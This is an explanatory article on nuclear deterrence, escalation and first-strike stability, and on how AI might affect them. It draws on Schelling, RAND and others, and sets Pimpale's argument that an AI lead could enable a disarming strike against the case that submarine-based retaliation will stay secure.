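# Deterrence, escalation and crisis stability with AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

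## How deterrence and escalation work, and where AI enters

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Some writers also include large swarms of armed drones. Nuclear-armed states have relied mainly on deterrence to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Each tries to convince its rivals that attacking would leave them worse off than holding back. Artificial intelligence could destabilize this arrangement at several points, from the sensors that search for an enemy's missiles to the advice a head of government receives in a crisis. It could also make the arrangement more stable. Strategists disagree about the net effect, but most use the same vocabulary, which American theorists developed in the 1950s and 1960s for a contest between two superpowers.

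### Deterrence, compellence and the second strike

A state can deter an attack by threatening harm that outweighs the attacker's gain, such as the destruction of its cities. This is called deterrence by punishment. The state can also make the attack unlikely to succeed, for example with a fortified border or a working missile defence, which is called deterrence by denial. Punishment is the more direct method, but RAND, an American research organisation, judged it less reliable in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation for the US Air Force. An enemy with a lot at stake will endure severe harm, and if it also thinks the threatening state cares less about the quarrel than it does, it may doubt that the state will act. RAND therefore advised governments to back their threats with a visible capacity for denial.

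Along with a threat, deterrence requires a believable assurance that the rival will be safe if it holds back. A rival that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason for restraint. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists this reassurance among the conditions for success, together with clear communication, credibility and knowledge of what the adversary values.

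Compellence means using threats to make another party do or undo something, and it is usually harder than deterrence. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding text of the field first published in 1960, explained that the difference lies in who has to make the next move. A driver who parks across a road has blocked it, and any oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car unless it moves has to commit himself so that he really will have to ram it if it stays. Compellent threats therefore often involve a punishment that begins at once and continues until the other side gives in.

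Deterrence by punishment between nuclear powers depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) called this capability "assured destruction" and treated it as the essence of deterrence. The United States then had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 long-range bombers, some 40 per cent of them on high alert. The alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons. By McNamara's estimate, 400 of these would have killed over a third of the Soviet population and destroyed half of Soviet industry. An attacker could have eliminated four-fifths of the alert weapons and still faced that result if the rest got through.

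McNamara also used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not merely the ability to attack first, which any nuclear power has. This requires counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command. When two rivals each have a secure second strike, neither has a first-strike capability, and strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction.

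### The threat that leaves something to chance

Under mutual assured destruction, nuclear retaliation means suicide, so a threat to retaliate against anything smaller than an all-out attack, such as a blockade of West Berlin, is hard to believe. Schelling's solution was that a state can threaten to create a risk of war that neither side fully controls, rather than threaten to choose war. He imagined two people in a boat, one of whom wants the other to row. A threat to capsize the boat and drown them both is not believable, but rocking the boat is more convincing if it might really capsize.

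Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite their best efforts and drag down anyone roped to them. In the purest version, a state sets up a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Certain numbers start a total war, and the state cannot stop the wheel until its rival complies. The daily chance has to be small, because war may start before the rival has had time to give in. Schelling uses a risk of 1 per cent a week as an illustration. That comes to about 4 per cent over a month and 41 per cent over a year, which gives both sides a reason to settle early.

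The uncertainty in such a threat has to come from events that leaders do not control, such as false alarms, faulty communication, panic or a subordinate's decision. Keeping an enemy guessing about one's intentions is different. A government that says it may or may not retaliate, as it sees fit, has admitted that it is uncommitted, and its rival can infer that it would probably prefer not to. A crisis that ends peacefully does not discredit the threat, because avoiding disaster once does not show that the next crisis will be any less dangerous.

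Schelling's theory is uncomfortable because it makes the imperfections of command part of what deters an aggressor. He accepted that too much safety can weaken a threat. On his account, making nuclear decisions more reliable, with AI or by other means, also removes a little of the danger that makes aggressors cautious.

### Costly signals

Deliberately raising a shared risk persuades because it also endangers the party that raises it. It is an example of a costly signal, an act that carries information because a party with other intentions or abilities would find the sacrifice too great. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make it more damaging to go back on a threat or promise, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for instance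 to mobilise troops, and cannot recover it whether or not they fight.

Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time, because sending an army to the border costs money and its presence there changes what a leader loses by backing down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more mechanisms, instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, part of which the sender can later recover. In his experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

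### How conflicts escalate

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because participants may disagree about where thresholds lie, a state can escalate without noticing.

Deliberate escalation is the kind that deterrence addresses. A state knowingly crosses a threshold because it hopes to gain an advantage, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.

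Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately without foreseeing how the act will affect the other. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea after American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, which it then did. China had tried to give warning, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the point. RAND observes that threats do not help prevent this kind of mistake, because nobody has decided to escalate; each side needs to learn where the other's thresholds are.

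Governments have reasons to keep those thresholds secret, however. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that NATO might attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines even in a purely conventional war. Soviet leaders, fearing that they would soon be unable to retaliate, might then use nuclear weapons early. They could not have given this warning themselves without revealing their weakness. A government that discovered today that its submarines could be tracked would face the same problem.

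Accidental escalation comes from error, malfunction or unauthorised action. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Commanders can make such accidents rarer through training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement, but they cannot rule them out. Brinkmanship relies on this remaining risk, because a state that practises it deliberately raises the chance of an inadvertent or accidental war.

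### When striking first looks better than waiting

A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues (2006), in *Striking First*, give Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetype of pre-emption and its 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, as a classic case of prevention. Under international law, a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. Mueller and colleagues argue that the decision to launch either kind of strike depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much better it would be to strike first than to be attacked first.

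A short calculation makes this precise. Let L1 be the harm a state suffers if it strikes first, which comes from the enemy weapons that survive and retaliate. Let L2 be the harm it suffers if the enemy hits first, and p the chance that the enemy is about to do so. Waiting costs nothing if the enemy was never going to attack, so its expected cost is p × L2. Striking looks better when

p × L2 > L1, or in other words p > L1/L2.

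Suppose L2 is 100 and L1, the harm the rival's surviving weapons would do, is 60. A leader who reasons this way will wait unless the chance of an attack exceeds 60 per cent. If better sensors and more accurate weapons then cut L1 to 15, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. Such a leader, seeing a one-in-five chance of attack, would have watched closely before but would now attack first, even though the rival's intentions have not changed.

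Schelling stated the same condition by comparing the odds of an enemy attack with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In the example, those losses are L1 and L2 minus L1. The ratio is therefore 60 to 40 before the improvement and 15 to 85 after it, which are the same two thresholds expressed as odds.

Suppose two states, A and B, both start with a threshold of 60 per cent, meaning that each does better to strike first if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. A then learns to find B's mobile missiles, and its threshold drops to 15 per cent. In a crisis, B moves its missiles out of their garrisons to protect them, and A's analysts put the chance that B is preparing to attack at 30 per cent. A would have waited under the old threshold, but now it has a reason to strike. B can work this out too. Its own threshold is still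 60 per cent, but if it thinks A is more than 60 per cent likely to misread the move and attack, it does better to strike first. A can see this as well and has to raise its 30 per cent estimate. Both sides can therefore end up with a reason to strike first, although neither wanted a war. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear compounds in this way between rational players, cycle after cycle. His model gave each side a fixed and publicly known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error. When the chance was 20 per cent on each side, both took the danger into account and held back. When it was 80 per cent on one side and 20 on the other, the steadier player had to attack in self-defence, and the erratic one foresaw this and attacked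 too. Up to a threshold, the players' fears had no effect on their choices, and beyond it both attacked, so he found no gradual "multiplier". With one side's chance held at 20 per cent, the threshold for the other's was 50.

The model implies that a state may gain by being visibly unable to surprise its rival. Schelling even suggested that a state should pay to improve its enemy's alert system if it could. A fall in L1 can leave the state that achieves it in more danger than before, even though it looks like a military gain.

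First-strike stability depends less on how many weapons each side has than on how well they would survive an attack. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared the consequences of striking first with those of waiting, using the American and Soviet forces of their day, and found no undue instability. They also found that cuts in offensive forces do little for stability by themselves and can reduce it. They wanted governments to pair any reductions with better basing, because a smaller force that is easy to hit leaves less to retaliate with.

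Pre-emptive attacks have been rare, which gives some reason for calm, and Mueller and colleagues point to costs that the formula omits. In October 1973 Israel expected considerable military advantages from striking Egypt first but held back for political reasons. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders thought striking first would be so much worse than the existing situation that slight doubt about whether a Soviet attack was inevitable was enough to rule out a first strike. Such costs can be included in L1, but then L1 becomes a matter of judgment, as p always was. The inequality is a poor tool for predicting what a particular government will do. It is better for showing that anything that lowers L1 or raises the estimate of p makes waiting harder to defend.

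### Five ways in which AI enters

AI may help to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, which would lower L1. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, describes how AI, combined with drones, computer vision and sensors in space, makes it possible to track missiles and submarines that used to survive by moving or hiding. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, more cautiously describe "some additional risk" to such forces. They add that a threatened state might adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed, or might authorise field commanders in advance to fire. AI may also affect the warnings and advice a leader receives in a crisis, and therefore the leader's estimate of p. It could pick out real signals from noise, but it could also raise false alarms that people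 accept because they have less time to check and because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. A state could also use AI to automate a nuclear threat, as in Schelling's box. Strategists dispute whether rivals would find such a threat more believable. Lonergan points out that even if they did, they might doubt that anyone could call the machine off, which would make it harder to reassure them.

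The remaining two pathways do not depend on a confrontation between nuclear powers. In the first, AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, possibly for groups with no territory or government to threaten. RAND judged jihadist groups hard to deter because threats to punish elusive people have little credibility. By the same reasoning, deterring these groups would depend more on denial. In the second, leadership in AI could cause a war if rivals expected the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else and keep that position. This expectation would give them the classic motive for a preventive strike. Lonergan doubts that threats could reliably stop a state from developing an AI system that would give it such a lead, partly because nobody has good indicators of when a competitor is approaching the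 critical point.

### Nuclear relations in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American doubts about whether the US arsenal is large enough given China's nuclear build-up. China's motives for that build-up remain uncertain. In July it carried out a missile test in the Pacific, its third there after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus.

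Nuclear-armed states have responded by investing in deterrence. In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of American air and missile defences. President Macron said in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen other European states' security. In August Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of War for Policy, spoke of "rationally employable, limited options" with a chance of managing escalation favourably.

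Such measures can look different to a rival. The owner of a missile shield sees it as deterrence by denial, but a rival may also see it as lowering the owner's L1, because a defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the rival has left after the owner strikes first.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistani territory. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have not succeeded so far, and North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control, which was built by and for two superpowers, can be adapted to three nuclear peers. The calculations above also assume a single opponent, but the United States, Russia and China each have to ask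 whether enough of their forces would survive an attack by either of the others, or by both.

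## The case that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible

A state that could destroy every enemy nuclear weapon in one attack would face no retaliation, and its loss from striking first, L1 in the calculation above, would fall almost to zero. No nuclear power has been confident enough of this to try it on a major rival. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the obstacle has been expense rather than physical limits, and that a large lead in AI could remove it. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading country could then build satellites, interceptors and undersea drones faster than a rival could find new ways to protect its missiles.

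On Pimpale's account, an attacker has to do six things at once:

- prevent the victim from launching on warning;
- find and destroy the missile submarines at sea;
- find and destroy the mobile launchers, trucks that carry long-range missiles in Russia and China;
- destroy all the hardened silos, whose positions are known;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

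Success at one task can partly make up for failure at another. An attacker with good missile defences can still succeed if its strike misses a few launchers, but without them it has to destroy every submarine.

Pimpale's longer companion piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a scenario in which only the United States and China could attempt such a strike. Russia, which has no significant AI industry, appears only as a target. The AI does most programming and almost all routine office work, around the clock, but need not be superintelligent. The most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers sit in known garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. If the leading country's superiority were public, a rival that saw no hope of retaliating might also give in. Pimpale expects this leverage to matter even if nobody fires a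 weapon.

He considers defeating launch on warning the requirement for a disarming strike that depends least on AI. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten minutes or less. He estimates leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the evidence and order a reply. AI would mainly help with cyber operations that delay warnings or make them look unreliable. How far governments rely on launch on warning is uncertain. A 1981 US directive said that policy was not to depend on it, and in 1997 a White House official said the United States would confirm detonations before retaliating. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows for a response to reliable information about a massive launch, and a Chinese military text describes firing before enemy warheads land.

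### Accurate missiles and the taboo

Pimpale builds on an argument that predates the current AI boom. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, published in *International Security*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, explains that states protect their weapons by hardening them, concealing them and having many of them. Reductions since the Cold War had left states with fewer weapons, and better accuracy was defeating hardening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press estimated that by 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent.

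Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a 2023 symposium in Japan, gives similar figures for land-based missiles. Two Minuteman warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985, and the chance is now about 96 per cent. In an attack on 200 silos, that improvement would cut the expected number of survivors from 42 to 8. Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosions could wreck later arrivals, but Press says that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, a third warhead per silo would reduce the survivors to one or two. These figures hold only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, which is why launch on warning comes first on Pimpale's list.

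Accuracy also matters to the taboo, because it lets an attacker use smaller weapons. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive yield, so halving the miss distance lets a warhead with one-eighth of the yield destroy the same target. Press estimates that the miss distance of American missiles has halved about twice since 1985, which cuts the required yield to about one sixty-fourth. Greater accuracy can also let an attacker destroy a silo with an explosion in the air, which produces far less fallout than one at ground level.

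Fallout would cause most of the deaths in an attack on silos. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. He thinks very small warheads that land within 10 to 15 metres of their targets could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". No long-range missile now in service is known to be that accurate. An attacker would also have to hit bomber bases, which tend to be closer to cities, and the 1986 study estimated another 4.2 to 6.7 million immediate deaths there.

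He also treats the taboo as mainly about how many people would die. Leaders may instead object to using any nuclear weapon, in which case a smaller warhead would not change their minds. An attacker could get around that objection by carrying out counterforce strikes mostly with conventional weapons, which Press expects to be possible in the near future.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

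Press notes that during parts of the Cold War the United States tracked and trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that Moscow often did not know how exposed its fleet was. He attributes this to patient work with many sensors. American forces learned Soviet habits in peacetime, watched the routes submarines had to take, and practised following them. He therefore objects to studies that test each new sensor on its own and conclude that submarines are safe. But the advantage did not last, and in 2018 a retired senior US naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could be confident of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began.

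Pimpale hopes to combine three newer methods. One is synthetic aperture radar, in which a satellite sends out radio pulses and builds a detailed image from the echoes it receives as it moves. It works at night and through cloud. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so the radar would look for the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. This works best when the submarine is shallow or fast, but missile submarines on patrol try to stay deep and move slowly.

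Laser sensing, or LiDAR, measures how long a pulse of light takes to return. Some colours of light pass through seawater well enough to reveal a submarine, even a stationary one, within about 200 metres of the surface, but cloud and sea ice block the light.

Satellites could find a submarine but could not keep tracking it, so Pimpale suggests using underwater drones to follow it and report its position. Current drones lack the autonomy to do this and have difficulty carrying enough power for a long pursuit. He expects AI to provide the autonomy and thinks small nuclear power sources might provide the power.

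Pimpale concedes that none of these methods would be decisive alone and that some face firm physical limits. His argument depends on software combining many weak clues into a location. Press similarly argues that AI is good at picking out subtle patterns from noise. The task would also differ between targets. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, so a hunter would know roughly where to look but would have to search inside those defenses. American submarines disperse across the Atlantic and Pacific, so China would have to search whole oceans. Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient AI lead could build the necessary network in two to four years.

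Radar satellites have already defeated simpler forms of concealment. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) used commercially available radar images to show a North Korean missile submarine under an awning built to hide it from ordinary satellites. However, the submarine was docked at a known shipyard, and finding one on patrol is much harder.

Mobile launchers are easier targets than submarines because they are truck-sized vehicles on land, and radar satellites can already image moving trucks. According to Pimpale, these satellites pass over a given region about every half hour, and a launcher can drive from one shelter to another between passes. Enough satellites would close these gaps. The United States plans to build a constellation for tracking moving vehicles, with the first satellites launching in 2028. Pimpale acknowledges that a country could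 build such a constellation today without any AI advantage, and that covers and decoys could make it less effective within months. The threat to mobile launchers therefore depends less on an AI lead than the threat to submarines does.

### Intercepting what survives

The United States has 44 interceptors for defence against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24. A missile submarine can carry 10 to 20 missiles with as many as eight warheads each, so one submarine that escaped the first strike could overwhelm the system.

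Cost is the main reason the system is so small. The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country can add 1,000 missiles for $1 billion and its rival must spend $10 billion to counter them. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's cost stays the same, the rival can counter all 1,000 for $100 million. The country that is behind in AI could then no longer protect itself by adding missiles, because each one would cost it ten times what its rival spends to stop it.

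These prices assume that costs fall by a factor of 100, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut military costs by a factor of ten. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, and the two sides would spend the same. He also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting, the leader would need four per missile to stop about 96 per cent of them. Against 1,000 missiles, interceptors at $100,000 each would cost $400 million in total. That is still less than the missiles would cost, but about 40 missiles would get through.

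The costs look much worse for the leader if the interceptors are in orbit. Pimpale proposes about 100,000 of them, to hit missiles soon after launch and before they release their warheads. Most would be on the wrong side of the planet at any given moment, so he estimates that stopping one missile may take 10,000 in orbit, and stopping ten fired together from one place would take all 100,000. He puts the cost at about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. The leader would therefore spend about $2 billion for each extra missile that a submarine can fire in the same salvo.

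He answers that the shield would have to stop only the few missiles that survived the first strike. On this view, an orbital shield is worth buying only if a country can already find nearly all of its rival's submarines.

### Whether AI would make the hardware cheap

Pimpale's evidence that costs could fall so far comes mainly from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. He regards both as mostly mental work that AI could take over. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians' wages, materials, bought-in parts and some engineering. He also cites star trackers, devices that measure which way a satellite is facing. One can cost over $100,000, although its parts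 may cost only a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over few sales. Military products carry further costs for paperwork and security clearances.

The accounts support a smaller saving than he forecasts. If AI reduced the first two categories to nothing, total costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their present level, a two- to threefold reduction. For a tenfold reduction, the direct cost of production would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Mass production also weakens the argument, because design is a large part of the price when a company makes a few dozen units but a small part when it makes 100,000, whether or not AI does the design work.

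Only part of the saving he predicts for ground-based interceptors would come from AI. He expects the price of each to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but thinks a company like SpaceX could already make one for a quarter of the present price without AI research and development. AI would then account for the fall from about $17.5 million to $3 million, roughly a factor of six. Each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that AI would do little to make cheaper. The combined cost of an interceptor and its silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction, unless several interceptors shared a silo, as he suggests they could.

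The $20 billion estimate for the shield also assumes that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost $100, against about $1,600 now. At today's launch prices, and using the US government's 1988 estimate of interceptor prices for a similar scheme, adjusted for inflation, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $250 billion to $310 billion. More than half of the difference comes from the assumed fall in launch prices, which Pimpale attributes to reusable rockets, not AI.

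Pimpale himself names manufacturing as the biggest uncertainty. Much of the knowledge needed to make something reliably, thousands of times over, exists only in the habits of factory workers, and AI developers cannot easily train a model on knowledge that nobody has written down. Testing is another limit, because however good the AI, at some point a project can go no faster than people can run the experiments. The spending shares show that aerospace companies employ a lot of expensive office labour, but not that factories, test ranges and suppliers could expand as quickly as software can.

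### Fast research and slow factories

Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in June 2026, when Pimpale set his scenario between 2032 and 2038. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI will first outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for most of the acceleration.

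AI that could do all white-collar work would be more than Pimpale's scenario requires, and it would arrive at least four years before his window opens. But a country would still have to build the hardware. Pimpale estimates that, even with advanced AI, new satellites would take at least a year or two, missile defences three to five years and a new class of submarine five to seven. He thinks a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to achieve a disarming capability. Counting from the start of 2028, that gives a date between 2030 and 2033, somewhat earlier than his own. METR's estimate concerns the pace of AI research, and doubling that pace would not double the output of a rocket factory.

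The delay also affects how large the lead has to be. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished building, and could use it to protect its forces. His argument therefore requires the lead to grow, which he thinks might happen because better AI speeds up AI development and because governments may guard their laboratories' secrets more closely. The lead could also shrink. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains such an AI soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model.

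*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that also takes very advanced AI for granted, treats speed as the crux. It argues that new weapons arrived gradually enough during the Cold War for each side to adapt, but that the United States would have been sorely tempted to strike if it had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The essay expects AI to produce leaps of that size, but gives a disarming strike low odds without missile defence to back it up. It concludes that even an American victory in the AI race would probably not be enough against China, which has its own AI industry and could keep renewing its deterrent. Russia would be more exposed, and the smaller nuclear powers more exposed still. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time to catch up in AI, which is of little use if it is unable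 to do so.

### Acting on the belief

A government that fears losing its deterrent cannot wait to find out whether the sceptics are right about factories. Pimpale argues that governments would change policy if they believed AI might weaken nuclear deterrents, even before anyone had finished building the satellites or interceptors. Major powers would have reason to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, give leaders less time to decide, and threaten one another's satellites and AI industries.

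China has already reacted strongly to a much smaller threat. When the United States deployed the THAAD missile-defence system in South Korea for the stated purpose of stopping North Korean missiles, Beijing protested that it might help the Americans tell real Chinese warheads from decoys. Galileo argues in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that governments plan for the worst case, so a force that its owner believes to be vulnerable can be as destabilising as one that really is. Press likewise expects fear of a disarming strike to keep nuclear forces on higher alert, although he thinks a country can avoid launch on warning if it keeps a varied mix of hardened and mobile weapons.

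In terms of the earlier calculation, the weaker side's estimate of p has risen while its L1 has not changed. Missiles that arrive in ten minutes instead of thirty would add to the pressure to launch on warning or to let commanders decide whether to launch. Pimpale says that fear of an American first strike was reportedly one reason for China's move towards launch on warning, and he warns that signs of new short-flight missiles could push it closer to a hair trigger. He sees a limit to this, because at some point the danger of starting a war by accident exceeds the danger of being disarmed.

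## The case that nuclear retaliation will stay secure

How close a government should come to a hair trigger depends on how likely a disarming strike is. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*, that even a state with much better AI than its rivals would have little chance of carrying one out. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House. They explained the argument in more detail in an interview published in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

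The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants. According to Winter-Levy, the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the issue and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. AI would change this only if it took away the weaker side's ability to retaliate. An attacker could try to destroy the weapons, disable the command network that orders their use, or intercept the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three would probably fail. Lonergan likewise sees "a great deal of hype" in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

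### The odds of destroying everything

Loss (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that no state has launched a disarming strike so far because it would need to be certain of success, as even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage.

An attacker that is likely to destroy any one of a rival's nuclear weapons can be much less likely to destroy them all. If it has a chance p of finding and destroying each target, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying all n targets is pⁿ. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each of 10 submarines has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 per cent chance against each of 100 mobile launchers, it has about a 37 per cent chance of destroying every launcher. If the rival has both forces, the chance of destroying everything falls to about 22 per cent.

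| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten submarines assumes independence, meaning that one submarine's escape has no bearing on whether another escapes. That is unrealistic, because a sensor that reveals one quiet submarine will probably reveal others of the same design. Suppose a new sensor has a 95 per cent chance of working against the whole fleet and a 5 per cent chance of working against none of it. Each submarine still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance of sinking all ten is now also 95 per cent.

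In an intermediate case, the sensor has an 80 per cent chance of performing well, which gives a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, and a 20 per cent chance of performing poorly, which gives a 79 per cent chance. The average for each submarine is again 95 per cent, and the chance of sinking all ten is 74 per cent.

So a single breakthrough in detection could help an attacker more than the simple multiplication implies. But relying on one method is also risky for the attacker, since a decoy or hidden flaw that defeats the sensor once may defeat it everywhere. In the all-or-nothing case, failure leaves all ten submarines able to fire.

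### Searching the sea

In *Undersea nuclear forces* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2025), Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation over "the next 20 years and beyond". Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

Stefanick first considers an idealised search with no false alarms, in which the hunter always detects a submarine that comes within range. If the submarine stayed still, the hunter could sweep the area strip by strip and be sure of finding it by the end. A moving submarine may slip into water that the hunter has already covered. If T is the time needed for one full sweep, the chance of having found the submarine after time t is

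1 − e^(−t/T).

The chance of finding any one submarine never reaches 100 per cent. If one sweep takes ten days, the hunter needs about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance, 46 days for 99 per cent and 69 days for 99.9 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each submarine, the hunter would have a 99 per cent chance of finding all ten. It also has to keep track of each submarine it finds until it has found the rest.

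False alarms make submarines harder to detect in practice. A detection program has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise, and almost all of the ocean it examines is empty. If it is too sensitive, false alarms swamp its users, and if it is too cautious, it misses the submarine. A tracking program then tries to link successive contacts into a path, and it can easily link false alarms into a convincing one. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracker can fail even with unlimited computing power.

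This result bears on Pimpale's hope that software could combine many weak clues into a location. Better AI might sort real contacts from false ones more accurately, which would lower the density of false alarms, but the defender can raise it again with decoys. In shallow water, a looped recording of a real submarine may work as a decoy, because the water strips out the high frequencies that would help a distant listener tell the recording from a submarine. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 km.

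The hunting submarine is also at risk, because Russia and China can use aircraft, seabed sensors and powerful sonar against it in their home waters. Which side detects the other first depends on how quickly each searches. If the defender's sensors find the hunter at four times the rate at which the hunter finds its target, the defender makes the first detection 80 per cent of the time. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also pass through its own side's sensors to expose the follower, a tactic CIA analysts called "delousing".

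The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in service in 2022. In testimony on China's undersea forces, Horowitz (2026) said Beijing could use more advanced submarines, underwater drones and sensors to offset American advantages. Stefanick expects such equipment to favour the defender, because a navy can install and maintain it more easily near home than across an ocean.

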